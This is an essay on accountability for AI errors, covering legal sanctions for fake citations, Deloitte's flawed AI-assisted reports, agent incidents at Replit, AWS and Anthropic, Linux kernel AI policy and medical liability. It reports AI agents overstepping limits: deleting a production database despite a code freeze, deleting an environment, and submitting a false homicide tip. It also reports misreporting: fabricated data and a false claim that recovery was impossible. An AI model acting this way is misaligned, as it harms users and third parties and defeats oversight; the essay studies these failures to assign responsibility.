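The law firm Kegler Brown observes that appeals courts agree lawyers must verify what AI produces, but differ on how severely to punish those who don't. In February 2026 the Tenth Circuit imposed a $1,000 sanction, according to Bloomberg Government, and in *Fletcher* the Fifth Circuit ordered a lawyer who had also been evasive to pay $2,500. The following month, the Sixth Circuit ordered two lawyers to pay $15,000 each, plus their opponents' legal fees and double costs. LawSites' *Sixth Circuit Slaps Steep Sanctions on Two Lawyers for Fake Citations* (2026) quotes the court as explaining that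 smaller fines had "plainly been inadequate".

### The argument for full inheritance

On the strictest view, whoever signs a document should answer for an AI tool's mistakes as if she had made them herself. The argument for this is strong when the mistake is an invented citation. A lawyer with a legal database can look up a case in a minute or two, and it either exists or it doesn't. She may not even need to look up every case to discover that something is wrong. In *Lacey*, nine of the 27 citations were faulty. If one of the lawyers had checked five at random, the chance of finding at least one faulty citation would have been

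1 − (18/27 × 17/26 × 16/25 × 15/24 × 14/23) ≈ 0.89, or 89 per cent.

Judges cannot see how a lawyer researched a brief, and they have to rely on it to some extent. Wilner found the citations in *Lacey* persuasive and looked them up only because he wanted to learn more. He wrote that the false material had almost ended up in a judicial order. The signer is usually what economists call the least-cost avoider, the party that could have prevented the harm with the least effort or expense. If signers could escape responsibility by blaming the software, judges and opponents would have to repeat the research behind every brief.

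The signer also meets Matthias's conditions for blame much better than the payments manager does. The lawyer who signed the motions in *Johnson v. Dunn* had access to a good legal database, knew he was vouching for the contents, and could have delayed filing while he checked. He did not have to check each citation within twenty seconds. Elrod wrote that lawyers can no longer plead ignorance of the risk. Her court had decided against a special rule for AI because the existing rules already required accuracy.

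### Where checking stops being cheap

As AI makes fewer mistakes, spot checks become less useful. If only one of 60 citations is false, checking five at random will find it about 8 per cent of the time. To be sure of finding it, the lawyer has to check all 60, which might take an hour or two. That is still reasonable to ask of someone about to file a brief.

An agent's omissions are much harder to check than its citations. If an agent reads 300 decisions and cites 12, the lawyer can read the 12, but to find out whether it wrongly discarded an important case, she might have to look through the other 288. At ten minutes each, that would take 48 hours, and she would have little reason to use the agent. Opinion 512 calls for her to correct the omission of controlling authority but does not explain how she would discover it. She could test the agent beforehand on questions she already knows the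 answers to, much like the ABA's sample of contracts, and then run a few searches of her own. A court could reasonably accept this as an adequate inquiry under Rule 11 even if the agent still missed something. The rulings so far don't settle whether it would be adequate, because the lawyers in those cases had skipped much easier checks.

Errors of reasoning vary more in how long they take to catch. In *Fletcher*, Elrod observed that AI errors now often take the form of false quotations or misstatements of real cases. To catch these, a lawyer has to read the decision, not just confirm that it exists. Some errors can be caught quickly. The barrister in *Ayinde* wrote that a statute required the council to provide housing during a review, when the statute says only that the council "may" do so. It is harder to notice a subtle difference between cases that are all quoted correctly. Manasco distinguished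 invented citations from legal points that people can reasonably debate, so a lawyer who signs a plausible but weak argument is unlikely to face sanctions for it. Her client could still sue her for negligence, but would have to show that a competent lawyer would have noticed the flaw.

The argument that supervisors inherit full responsibility for an AI's errors is weakest when a junior lawyer has little choice about using the tool. The paralegal in *Ayinde* escaped blame, but she had not signed anything and had raised the problem with her supervisor. The lawyer who signed the filings in *Johnson v. Dunn* was punished for trusting his boss. His firm, Butler Snow, admitted that it needed to tell junior lawyers clearly that they must verify what they sign, even when a senior lawyer sends it. That is hard for junior lawyers to do when their careers depend on the person whose work they are checking.

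Butler Snow had at least restricted the use of AI. If a firm instead gave a new associate two hours to produce a brief with an agent and refused her request for more time, she would still have a duty to check the brief before signing it. But the firm could hardly claim, as Butler Snow did, that it had tried to prevent the error. Rule 11 would normally make the firm jointly responsible, and the partner who set the deadline could be in breach of Rule 5.1. If a court punished only the associate, she would be what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

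None of these courts made an AI vendor pay. Rule 11 allows judges to sanction lawyers, firms and parties, and the vendors were none of these. A lawyer who wanted a vendor to contribute would have to sue it separately and overcome the disclaimers in its contract. Evidence that the product was unreliable might not help her much. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found hallucination rates of 17 to 33 per cent in leading AI legal research tools, which have probably improved since the tests. In *Farris*, the Sixth Circuit cited the same article as a reason the lawyer should not have trusted the product without checking.

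## Consultants and auditors: Deloitte's refund and the signed audit

A judge who finds an invented case in a legal brief can summon the lawyer who signed it, but a consulting report usually carries only the firm's name. When AI puts false references into a report, the client can complain to the firm but often doesn't know which person was at fault. Deloitte, one of the "Big Four" accounting and consulting firms, has had this problem with three governments since 2025.

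### The welfare report

In December 2024 Australia's employment department hired Deloitte to review the IT system behind automated penalties for people on welfare. CFO Dive puts the original contract at about A$440,000. Deloitte delivered its final report in July 2025, and the department published it.

Castanet's *Deloitte to partially refund Australian government for report with apparent AI-generated errors* says that Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at Sydney University, found up to 20 errors in Deloitte's report. He first noticed a book supposedly written by Lisa Burton Crawford, another professor at his university. He had never heard of it, and the title seemed outside her field. He alerted the media, and on 22 August the Australian Financial Review asked the department for an explanation.

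Emails released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations contain the journalist's list of errors. Deloitte had cited two books by Crawford that do not exist and an article by Carolyn Adams that apparently doesn't either. It had also given the wrong title for a real article by Terry Carney. A second batch of the department's emails covers a more serious error. Deloitte had quoted a federal judge, whose name it misspelled, on the government's burden of proving a welfare debt, citing paragraphs 25 and 26 of a court order that has no such paragraphs.

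The department had also checked the report. Three days before delivery, an official sent Deloitte a list of formatting problems that included broken links in 11 footnotes. But Deloitte had cited Crawford's supposed books without links, so testing links could not expose them. Someone would have had to search for each title, which takes about a minute.

### What Deloitte disclosed, and when

The department had agreed to one use of AI, a tool based on ChatGPT that helped analyse the system's code. In a letter of 2 September 2025, which the Department of Finance later released, Deloitte described two other uses. At the end of the project, its staff had used ChatGPT and an in-house tool called MyAssist to complete and format citations and to shorten a summary of the court case. Deloitte wrote that staff had reviewed MyAssist's output, as their training required, and had corrected some errors but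 missed others.

These were tools that staff prompted with text, rather than agents working through a long task alone. Deloitte's staff had the source list and the draft citations when they wrote the prompt, so they could have compared the finished footnotes with the list. The reviewers were therefore in a better position than the payments manager, who had twenty seconds for each payment, although nobody has published how much time the reviewers had.

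Deloitte also wrote that it had told the employment department what caused the errors. The department replied six days later that Deloitte had apologised for badly transcribed citations but had never mentioned AI as the cause. It asked Deloitte to correct the record and noted that Deloitte had admitted breaking its own policy on telling clients about AI.

The revised report, published on 3 October, disclosed the AI tool that the department had approved for analysing code. Deloitte's covering letter mentions no similar disclosure about the AI use that caused the errors in the citations. A reader of the new methodology section could have concluded that the department had agreed to that use.

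Deloitte corrected the footnotes, rewrote the summary of the court case and edited the prose. Tadros and Karp counted more than a dozen deleted references and footnotes (*Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report*, 2025). The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a further corrected version in February 2026 (*Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review*, 2025).

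Deloitte maintained throughout that its findings and recommendations were unaffected. That may be true, since much of the work was an analysis of computer code. But if removing a source changes nothing, it probably wasn't supporting much. Rudge called the citations "tokens of legitimacy" that the report's writers had not read.

### Who paid

Deloitte repaid the last instalment of its fee, A$97,587.11, or about 22 per cent of the contract price. The department argued that this payment was for a report that met professional standards, and that Deloitte's report did not meet them.

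The department's contract was with Deloitte, not with the individual consultants, so it didn't need to find out which of them had pasted the citations into ChatGPT. A firm that agrees to produce something is generally bound by that promise whether a partner, a graduate or software does the work. A client that sued for negligence instead of breach of contract could in principle name a careless consultant, but the firm would usually be vicariously liable and has more money.

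People outside the contract have much weaker claims. In Deloitte's *Targeted Compliance Framework Statement of Assurance* (2025), the firm accepts no duty of care to anyone except the Australian government. A welfare recipient who lost a payment because officials relied on a false statement of law would have trouble recovering anything from Deloitte. The firm's letters also carry a notice that a statutory scheme limits its liability, though such a limit matters little when the client wants only a quarter of the fee refunded.

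Officials told senators in December 2025 that they might seek more money if an inquiry found that Deloitte had broken the government's code of conduct for suppliers. The Department of Finance's *Integrity in Procurement* (2026) lists the other possible consequences of a breach, which all fall on the supplier and include remedial work, cancellation of a contract and exclusion from future ones.

### Who was named

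The department's published letters, the reported Senate evidence and the press coverage do not name any reviewer whom Deloitte disciplined. The department blacked out the names of most Deloitte staff before releasing its correspondence, including those who signed the September letters.

The best available account of what happened inside the firm is an Australian Financial Review story reproduced in Media Dragon's *Deloitte partner exits over AI error-riddled report* (2025). An unnamed source told the newspaper that the partner responsible for the report was "retiring" from the partnership. Natalie James, the head of the employment department, told senators she believed Deloitte had disciplined staff for failing to check AI output, but she did not know how many. Someone at the firm probably faced consequences, but nobody outside it can tell whether that was the partner, a manager or the junior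 employee who ran the prompt.

The only Deloitte name on the apology was Joanne Gorton, the chief executive. In her letter of 14 October, Deloitte (2025) took responsibility for the fact that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". This is hard to reconcile with the firm's letter six weeks earlier, which described a review that had followed policy but missed some errors. The difference matters to the reviewers because the earlier letter implies that they did their job imperfectly, while the later one implies that somebody did not do it.

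### How a firm passes the loss inward

Each partner in a large firm loses little from a refund. If 1,000 partners split A$97,587 equally, each would lose less than A$100. A firm that wants its staff to check AI output more carefully has to penalise individuals for mistakes, by cutting a partner's share of the profits, withholding a bonus, delaying a promotion or dismissing someone. English law also allows an employer, in principle, to recover its loss from a careless employee, but employers rarely try.

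In an earlier Australian case, which did not involve AI, the government sanctioned a company, and the company then decided who inside it should face consequences. In August 2024 the finance department suspended the research company McNair yellowSquares from its panel of approved advisers. McNair commissioned an investigation, which blamed an employee who had acted outside company policy. The company dismissed the employee, its managing director resigned, and it introduced spot checks by supervisors. The department lifted the suspension a year later.

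Employers are well placed to make that decision because they can see drafts, messages and timesheets that a client never sees. They can distinguish a consultant who ignored the rules from one who had only an hour to check 140 footnotes. But they also have a reason to choose badly, because blaming one person is easier than admitting that the firm sold more work than its staff could review. Barbara Pocock, a Greens senator, made a similar objection when she said that removing one partner would not change Deloitte's culture.

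Evidence from auditing partly supports her argument. In November 2026 Australia's corporate regulator reported on 558 internal complaints about audits at the Big Four, of which 35 raised questions about the conduct of an audit or misuse of a client's information. The Straits Times' *Australian regulator finds more suspected audit misconduct at Big Four firms* reports that the firms had investigated a number of these concerns as workplace matters rather than audit quality problems. Firms sacked or replaced some staff, according to HeadTopics' *ASIC Finds 35 Serious Misconduct Allegations at Big Four Audit Firms*, but did not seem to have checked whether the same faults had occurred in other audits. The complaints were not about AI, but a firm that responds the same way to a bad AI-assisted report may punish a reviewer without changing the deadline that left her too little time to check it.

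### Newfoundland and Western Australia

Deloitte's Canadian business had a similar failure with a more expensive report, a C$1.6 million staffing plan for Newfoundland and Labrador's health service. In November 2025, the local news outlet The Independent reported that at least four of its citations did not exist. Some were fake studies attributed to real researchers (Paoli, 2025, *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report*). Deloitte later admitted that AI was the cause, according to Canadian Accountant, and the province revised its contracting templates in January 2026.

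*Deloitte used AI in $1.6M government report* (Brake, 2026) reports that the province's accounting regulator, which can suspend an accountant's licence, decided to investigate a resident's complaint but then found it had no power to do so. The province had hired Deloitte Inc., a consulting company that is not registered with the regulator. Deloitte LLP, the accounting firm, is registered, but neither it nor any of the regulator's members worked on the report. The report carried only the name "Deloitte", so the province got the reputation of a regulated profession but could not rely on its disciplinary system.

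The Western Australian case involved a smaller fee but brought the harshest response. The state paid A$166,000 for a study of merging three universities in Perth. Times Higher Education's *Revise and resubmit* (2026) credits internet users with finding the errors. Stanciuc (2026), in *WA seeks Deloitte refund over flawed AI-aided report*, reports that the first complaints about invented references appeared in a Reddit post in October 2026. Guardian Australia then found wrong totals in an appendix, one of which gave the sum of two costs as A$399 million instead of A$659 million. Deloitte had disclosed in the report that it used AI for research, summaries and proofreading, so disclosing AI use evidently does not remove the need to check the work. It is unclear whether AI also caused the arithmetic errors.

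Deloitte at first called the errors minor, and the government accepted that they did not alter the findings. But in November the state suspended the firm from most of its government work for three months and demanded the whole fee back, according to HeadTopics' *Deloitte Banned from WA Government Work After AI Report Errors*. Deloitte had not yet repaid it when the minister announced the suspension. A suspension could easily cost the firm more than the refund, which gives its leaders a better reason to pay for review. It also hurts Deloitte teams that had nothing to do with the universities.

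### An auditor signs in her own name

A statutory audit is a legally required examination of a company's accounts. Investors and lenders who never hired the auditor rely on it, so legislators have been less willing to accept a firm's name in place of an individual's.

Under the UK's Companies Act 2006, a firm that audits a company must appoint a "senior statutory auditor", who signs the report in her own name on the firm's behalf. She must be a "responsible individual", someone the firm has authorised to sign audits. Under the Act, signing does not expose her to any civil liability she would not otherwise have, and a company suing over a negligent audit would still normally sue the firm. But it is a crime for an eligible auditor to knowingly or recklessly cause the report to include something misleading, and regulators can fine the senior statutory auditor or exclude her from the profession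 even if she was only careless.

The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates UK auditors, used these powers after the construction company Carillion collapsed. In 2023 it fined KPMG £21 million for failures in its audits of the company, fined the lead partner £350,000, and excluded him from the profession for ten years. Australia's employment department could not impose similar penalties on the partner behind the welfare report, whom it has not named.

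In the United States, the audit firm signs the audit report. Since 2017, firms that audit listed companies have also had to name the lead partner in a public filing with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. The Board sets the standards for these audits and can discipline the partner personally.

### Supervising an audit done partly by AI

The American standard on supervision, AS 1201, makes the lead partner responsible for the audit and for proper supervision of the team. The partner can get help with this from other team members. Those supervising must tell people what their work is for, have them report significant problems, and review whether the results support the conclusions. How closely they need to supervise depends on the risk of a serious error in the accounts and on each person's ability.

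The UK standard, ISA (UK) 220, is similar. A partner can assign procedures to others but remains responsible overall for the audit's quality, and must be involved enough throughout to judge whether the conclusions are sound. The standard treats software as a resource that has to be suitable for the job, and warns about automation bias, the tendency to accept automated output without adequate checking. Under these rules, an AI agent is a tool rather than a junior colleague, and the partner has to consider whether it is suitable and whether the people using it have checked its work.

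Neither standard requires the partner to guarantee every figure. Suppose an agent matches 5,000 sales invoices to delivery records and flags 12 that do not match. If the team examines only those 12, it will never find an invoice that the agent wrongly matched. If it also rechecks 60 of the others at random, it has about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one bad match when 5 per cent are bad (1 − 0.95^60), but only about a 45 per cent chance when 1 per cent are. A partner who considered what size of error would matter, chose a sample accordingly and recorded the reasons could therefore have supervised properly and still missed something. That partner would have a much stronger defence than one who signed after glancing at the agent's summary.

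The FRC published guidance on AI in audit in June 2025 and issued more in 2026 as interest moved to agents. The 2025 guidance works through a hypothetical AI tool and explains what auditors should document when they use one. Guidance can help firms apply the auditing standards but cannot relax them, so the responsible individual who signs the audit still answers for work that an agent did.

She depends heavily on her firm to do this well. Audit firms usually test and approve software centrally, and a partner with a deadline cannot repeat that testing for each client. When the FRC reviewed the UK's six largest audit firms in 2025, it found that they did not formally monitor how their automated tools affected audit quality. A partner at one of those firms could be personally disciplined for relying too much on a tool whose effect on audits her firm had not formally measured.

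## Software engineers and agents that act before anyone checks

An audit partner can review an agent's work before she signs, but software engineers often connect agents directly to running systems, where a command takes effect as soon as the agent issues it. If the command is wrong, there is no reviewer to blame for missing it. Blame then has to rest on something earlier, such as the instructions or access someone gave the agent, or the way the vendor built it.

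### Replit and the deleted database

Replit sells an online service in which an AI agent builds software from a user's descriptions. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was using it to make a web app for a database of business contacts. He also kept the database on Replit, according to an article reposted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*. The agent could change both the code and the production (live) database.

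Lemkin had told the agent not to change any code without permission, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). SFist (2025) quotes a standing instruction to "always show all proposed changes before implementing". Lemkin had also declared a code freeze, a period when nobody changes the software. On the ninth day he found the agent had deleted the database anyway. By his account, it also fabricated reports and user data and told him recovery was impossible.

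Replit restored the data. The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start guide described a rollback feature that reverses changes to the database as well as the code. Lemkin apparently took the agent's word that the data couldn't be recovered instead of checking the guide.

He blamed the product, and asked how anyone could use it for live systems if it "ignores all orders and deletes your database". Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and said that the company would separate development databases from those holding live data. Nolan (2025) reports in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* that the agent also apologised, for "a catastrophic failure on my part". The agent's apology is not reliable evidence of why the deletion happened, because a model asked an angry question about a deleted database will tend to produce a contrite answer.

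Lemkin's instructions were clear, but the model received the freeze he announced in the chat as text, along with everything else. Models usually follow such instructions, but nothing forces them to. Permissions, however, are enforced by other software. If the agent's account has no right to delete records, the database rejects the command whatever the model produces. In the bookkeeping firm, the accounts agent could ignore an instruction never to pay more than £5,000, but a £5,000 limit set at the bank would block the payment.

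Replit was best placed to impose the permission, since it designed both the agent and the environment it worked in. It also sells to people who can't program and may not know to keep a separate database for testing. But Lemkin was partly to blame. Tom's Hardware reports that by the eighth day he had already complained of "rogue changes", overwritten code and fake data. He knew by then that the agent didn't reliably follow orders, yet he left it connected to data he cared about.

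### Amazon and Kiro

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, makes a coding agent called Kiro and uses it internally. In mid-December 2025, Cost Explorer, which shows AWS customers their spending, reportedly failed for about 13 hours in one region of mainland China. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* records the cause as disputed.

The Financial Times broke the story in February 2026, relying on four unnamed people familiar with the matter. CRN's *AWS Outage Was 'Not AI' Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* reports that, by their account, AWS engineers let Kiro make changes to fix a problem, and Kiro chose to "delete and re-create the environment". Engineers sometimes rebuild an environment, the collection of settings and resources that a program runs on, to clear a fault, but the program may be unavailable until they finish. The exact instruction that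 the engineers gave Kiro is not public. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* quotes one of the newspaper's sources as saying that the engineers had let the agent work "without intervention" and that such outages were "entirely foreseeable".

Amazon published a rebuttal the next day, attributing the interruption to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". The role (the set of permissions under which the work ran) was set up wrongly, and Amazon wrote that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. The interruption affected one service in one of 39 regions, and no customer contacted Amazon about it. According to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, the company also objected to the word "outage".

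### Was it a user's error?

Amazon is right that the access mattered, because Kiro could not have deleted the environment if the role had not allowed it. Engineers have a long-standing rule, called least privilege, that an account gets only the access its job requires. To see the need for that rule here, they only had to know that an account with permission to delete things will sometimes delete the wrong one. They did not have to predict that Kiro would delete the environment that day. Matthias's argument about learning machines leaves out this kind of general foresight.

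The AI may still have been a cause. Excessive access does no harm until someone or something uses it badly. An engineer with the same permissions, asked to fix a fault in a billing tool, might well have tried something less drastic first. Amazon said that the problem could occur with manual action, but that doesn't establish how much more often it occurs with an agent. A company would want to know this when deciding how much access to give Kiro.

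The comparison with manual work is also weaker if Kiro could delete the environment without the approval an engineer would have needed. A secondary account in the AI Incident Database states that AWS did not require peer review of changes made by AI, although a human engineer would typically need a colleague's approval to change a live system. If that is correct, the missing review would be the fault of whoever wrote the approval rules, and calling the deletion "user error" would blame the wrong person.

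It also isn't obvious who the user was. It could be the engineer who started Kiro or the administrator who configured the role. Both were presumably Amazon employees, and Amazon also built the agent, so a customer who couldn't open Cost Explorer would hold Amazon responsible either way. The label matters more to the engineer, whose colleagues may read it as a judgment on her work, and to companies that buy Kiro. In another statement, quoted in PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool*, AWS stressed that users configure what Kiro may do and that by default it asks for authorisation before acting. If an outside customer had the same outage, AWS could make the same argument, and someone other than Amazon would bear the loss.

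The default helps Amazon's case, because a customer who switches off the approval requests has made a choice and should answer for some of what follows. But vendors know that many people switch them off, as Anthropic's figures on its own coding agent showed, so they should probably make the most destructive commands harder to authorise in advance than the rest.

Amazon has since added what it calls "numerous safeguards", including mandatory peer review for production access. This may mean that a second engineer checks each change to a live system, or that she checks who and what can get into the system at all. Either way, Amazon changed a company-wide rule, which suggests that its managers saw the incident as more than one person's slip. But companies also tighten rules after ordinary human mistakes, so the change is not an admission that Kiro was at fault. The rule also makes the reviewer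 a supervisor, and if another agent deletes something important, she may be on record as having approved its access.

### When the instruction is wrong

In a different kind of failure, an American retailer sent more than 18,000 customers false refund and cancellation notices because of a mistake in an employee's instructions to the AI, Leeron Walter of the monitoring-software company Teramind told Bloomberg. Entrepreneur adds that thousands of service requests followed.

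If Walter's account is accurate, the employee was more directly at fault than anyone who used Kiro or Replit, because the agent apparently followed the faulty instructions it was given. But the messages went out in under six hours, an average of at least 50 a minute. If the employee had noticed the problem after ten minutes, about 500 customers would already have received one. Many companies would not let a junior employee write to that many customers without a colleague reading the message first, yet the retailer evidently let the agent message all of its recipients on the basis of one person's untested instructions.

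Nobody has reported whether the retailer disciplined the employee. Its managers could fairly have criticised the instructions, but whoever set up the system decided to let those instructions take effect that quickly.

### Answering for access

Responsibility for permissions differs from responsibility for review, and often belongs to someone else. A reviewer is responsible for one decision about one action, often made in a hurry, while the person who grants an agent access is responsible for everything the agent might plausibly do with it. The person granting access can take a week to decide, so she can't offer the payments manager's excuse of having had only twenty seconds. She can say that the agent needed the access to be useful.

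Suppose an agent takes 200 actions a day on a company's systems, and one action in 10,000 is a disastrous deletion. The company should expect a disaster about every 50 working days. If a reviewer checks every action and catches 41 per cent of the bad ones, the rate at which managers found errors in the ALEX-3 experiment, the average gap grows to about 85 working days. If the company instead removes the agent's permission to delete, the agent can no longer cause this kind of disaster.

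An agent may sometimes need to delete things. If two of its 200 daily actions are deletions, the company can have it stop and ask for approval before those two. The reviewer then makes two decisions a day instead of 200 and can spend ten minutes on each. Good permissions therefore make review easier. A manager who gives an agent unlimited access and then asks someone to watch everything it does has made that person's job nearly impossible.

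Permissions can't prevent every harmful action. The retailer's system needed to send emails, and a false email requires the same permission as a true one. Limiting how many emails the system can send, or testing on a few recipients first, is more useful here than a ban. Someone still has to set the limit, and that person is responsible if they never considered it.

### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

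When a vendor runs its own agent, it can't blame a customer for the permissions the agent was given. In July 2026 Anthropic was running an automated test in which its model Claude Haiku 4.5 made up example tasks and carried them out on randomly selected web pages. One was a Philadelphia police page that collects information about unsolved murders. At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July, the model filled in the form, claiming to have seen someone "matching the description" near the place named on the page. It left the name and contact fields blank, according to Entrepreneur's *Claude Submitted a Fake Homicide Tip to Police*.

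Anthropic had instructed the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, make purchases or "submit anything destructive". *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, from The Pulse of NH, quotes the company explaining that the instructions did not rule out submitting forms. A false lead in a murder inquiry is arguably destructive, but a list of prohibitions covers only what its author thought of, and this author was trying to anticipate what a model might do on randomly chosen pages. Anthropic could have run the test on copies of websites, where a submitted form would reach no one.

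The tip did little damage. The police website marked it as spam, and it never reached investigators. Police found no sign of unauthorised access to their systems. Anthropic also disclosed that its agents had submitted 20 visa applications to the State Department, all of them incomplete and never processed. According to Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), the cases the company had identified had minimal real-world impact.

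The delay in detecting and reporting the tip is more troubling. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* reports that, according to the dates Anthropic gave the police, the company discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police on 7 October, nine days later. The police had not known about the tip and called the delay "unacceptable". If the spam filter had let the tip through, detectives could have had a false sighting in their file for more than two months.

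Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, responded to the disclosures by writing that an authorised person should always be able to pause or shut down a model mid-task. A stop button is sensible for long tasks, but it would not have prevented this tip, because the model needed only to submit one form and nobody at Anthropic noticed for ten weeks. Preventing it would have required someone watching at that moment, or software that blocked the form until a person approved it.

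Anthropic was the developer, deployer and supervisor, so there was no contract to dispute. It stopped the test when it found the tip, notified the agencies involved, briefed the White House, published its report on 9 October and restricted some internet access during testing. It also began changing how it trains its models, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026). Police officials met the company's representatives, according to *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (2026). Public criticism was directed at the company, and no employee became publicly associated with the mistake.

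Criminal law fits the incident badly. iTnews' *Anthropic discloses fake tip to police among new rogue AI incidents* points out that Pennsylvania makes it an offence for a person to knowingly give police false information. The model is not a person, and nothing suggests that anyone at Anthropic knew about the tip when the model sent it. This leaves a responsibility gap, but only for this offence. Anthropic still owed the police an explanation, whether or not anyone there was at fault, and it could have faced a negligence claim if the tip had caused a loss that the law compensates.

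### The Linux rule

The developers of Linux have a written policy on who is responsible for an AI tool's work. Linux is an operating system whose core, the kernel, runs on most of the world's servers and on every Android phone. Thousands of people propose changes to it, called patches, and engineers known as maintainers decide which to accept. Each patch carries a "Signed-off-by" line naming the person who submits it. By adding the line, she certifies the Developer Certificate of Origin, a short statement that she has the right to contribute the code under the kernel's licence.

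The Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* forbids AI agents from adding this line, because only a human can legally certify the statement. The human submitter must review all the AI-generated code, make sure it complies with the licence, add her own sign-off and take "full responsibility for the contribution". An AI assistant that finds a bug must leave the result for a person to review and must never send anything itself. A person therefore decides whether to send the agent's work, a step that was missing in Philadelphia.

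The policy also prevents submitters from excusing a fault by saying the model wrote that part, and it tells maintainers whom to ask about the code. It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* explains that the certificate exists so that a human is accountable for every patch, whether or not AI helped. Maintainers add their own sign-off lines when they pass a patch along, so the record shows who submitted the code and who accepted it.

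"Full responsibility" is narrower than it sounds. The certificate covers the origin of the code, not its quality, and the kernel's licence disclaims warranties and most liability. If a bad patch crashes a hospital's servers, the hospital would have little chance of recovering its loss from the submitter under that licence. The submitter mainly risks her standing. Maintainers can demand a fix, remove her code, or stop reading her patches. This is a serious penalty for an engineer whose career depends on contributing to Linux, but it matters much less to a stranger who wants a single patch to her name.

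An earlier version of the policy, which shipped with Linux 7.0, also asked contributors to disclose AI help in an "Assisted-by" line that named the tool and model. In July 2026 the developer Jeff Layton proposed dropping the line because not everyone complied, it gave AI companies free advertising, and nobody was sure what the information was for. Pinchart (2026), replying to Layton, noted that another kernel document still asked contributors to disclose their tools. By November the main AI policy no longer included the section on attribution, though it kept the human sign-off. The change is understandable if the submitter is fully responsible for the patch whether or not the model is named. Still, if a model has a known weakness, its name might help a maintainer decide where to look for mistakes.

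The policy burdens reviewers most. The submitter has to read every line the AI wrote, which uses up much of the time it saved her. Sumner could not have moved Bun to Rust in 11 days under this rule, because he relied on tests instead of reading a million lines. The policy may still be worthwhile for the kernel, because a mistake could reach so many machines and some faults are hard to find by testing.

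Maintainers have to deal with submitters who sign patches without reading them. If 100 people each send one untested AI patch in a week, and a maintainer takes 20 minutes to reject each, she works 33 hours on rejections, while each submitter may have worked only a few minutes. The kernel's developers have evidently had this problem, since they write in the policy that maintainers "waste too much time analyzing unverified reports and untested fixes". The policy now requires an AI assistant to try to reproduce any bug that isn't trivial, write a fix, test it, and state plainly what it could not test. These steps move some of the checking back to the submitter's side, but they can't guarantee that the submitter read the code, so a careful maintainer still has to read it.

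## Doctors who follow or overrule AI

Doctors risk a lawsuit if they reject an AI system's advice that was right or follow advice that was wrong, whereas a kernel maintainer can reject an AI-written patch she distrusts at little risk to herself. Most medical AI only advises, for example by flagging a suspicious scan. In Utah, though, AI agents have begun to renew prescriptions and write new ones, under agreements that let doctors check less of the work as each pilot goes on.

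### How the law judges a doctor

Malpractice is negligence by a professional. Courts compare a doctor's treatment with the standard of care, which is roughly what a reasonably competent doctor in the same specialty would have done in the same situation. A doctor can meet this standard and still be wrong, because competent doctors sometimes miss things. In an American trial, each side usually hires doctors to testify about what competent practice required, and the jury decides whom to believe.

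Jurors know how the case turned out, which makes it hard for them to judge the doctor fairly. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin as observing that once someone points out an abnormality on an X-ray, jurors can see it themselves and are reluctant to excuse a specialist who missed it. The specialist is in an even worse position if an AI system flagged the abnormality while she could still have acted on it.

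A doctor can be sued for overruling an AI system or for following it, and may have no way of knowing at the time whether the system is right. Suppose an AI system flags a possible brain bleed on a scan, and the radiologist decides that it is a harmless shadow. If the patient did have a bleed, his lawyer will tell the jury that the radiologist ignored a warning. Now suppose an AI system recommends an unusually high dose of a drug, and a doctor prescribes it. If the drug injures the patient, his lawyer will look for an expert to testify that no competent doctor would have chosen that dose, and the software's recommendation is not a defence by itself.

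Legal scholars worried mainly about doctors who follow unusual advice from AI. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested this concern on 2,000 American adults. Each read one of four stories in which an AI system recommended standard or nonstandard care, the doctor accepted or rejected the recommendation, and the decision harmed the patient. Participants judged a doctor less harshly for accepting advice to give standard care than for rejecting it. When the AI recommended nonstandard care, rejecting the advice did not similarly soften their judgment. Following the AI was therefore safer for doctors than the scholars had expected, at least when ordinary people judged them.

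### Radiologists before mock jurors

Michael Bernstein, who studies radiology at Brown University, led a more detailed experiment, published in the journal NEJM AI in June 2025. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) puts the sample at more than 1,300 people. About half read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed, and the rest about one who had missed a cancer. The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of five versions of the story. The radiologist was wrong in all of them, and participants decided whether she had met her duty of care. The table shows the share who sided with the patient.

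| What participants read about the AI | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56% | 65% |
| The AI missed the problem too | 50% | 64% |
| The AI missed it too, and is wrong about 1% of the scans it clears | 34% | 56% |
| The AI found the problem | 73% | 79% |
| The AI found it, but half of its flags are false alarms | 49% | 73% |

When the AI had found the brain bleed that the radiologist missed, 73 per cent of participants sided against her, compared with 56 per cent when she had worked without AI. When the AI had missed the bleed too, 50 per cent sided against her, but the fall from 56 per cent could easily be chance.

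Information about error rates made a large difference in the brain-bleed story. Once participants knew that half of the AI's flags were false alarms, they were about as lenient as if there had been no AI. They also became more lenient when they learned that the AI was rarely wrong about the scans it cleared, presumably because a bleed that such a good system missed must have been hard to see. In the cancer story, both effects were smaller and could be due to chance.

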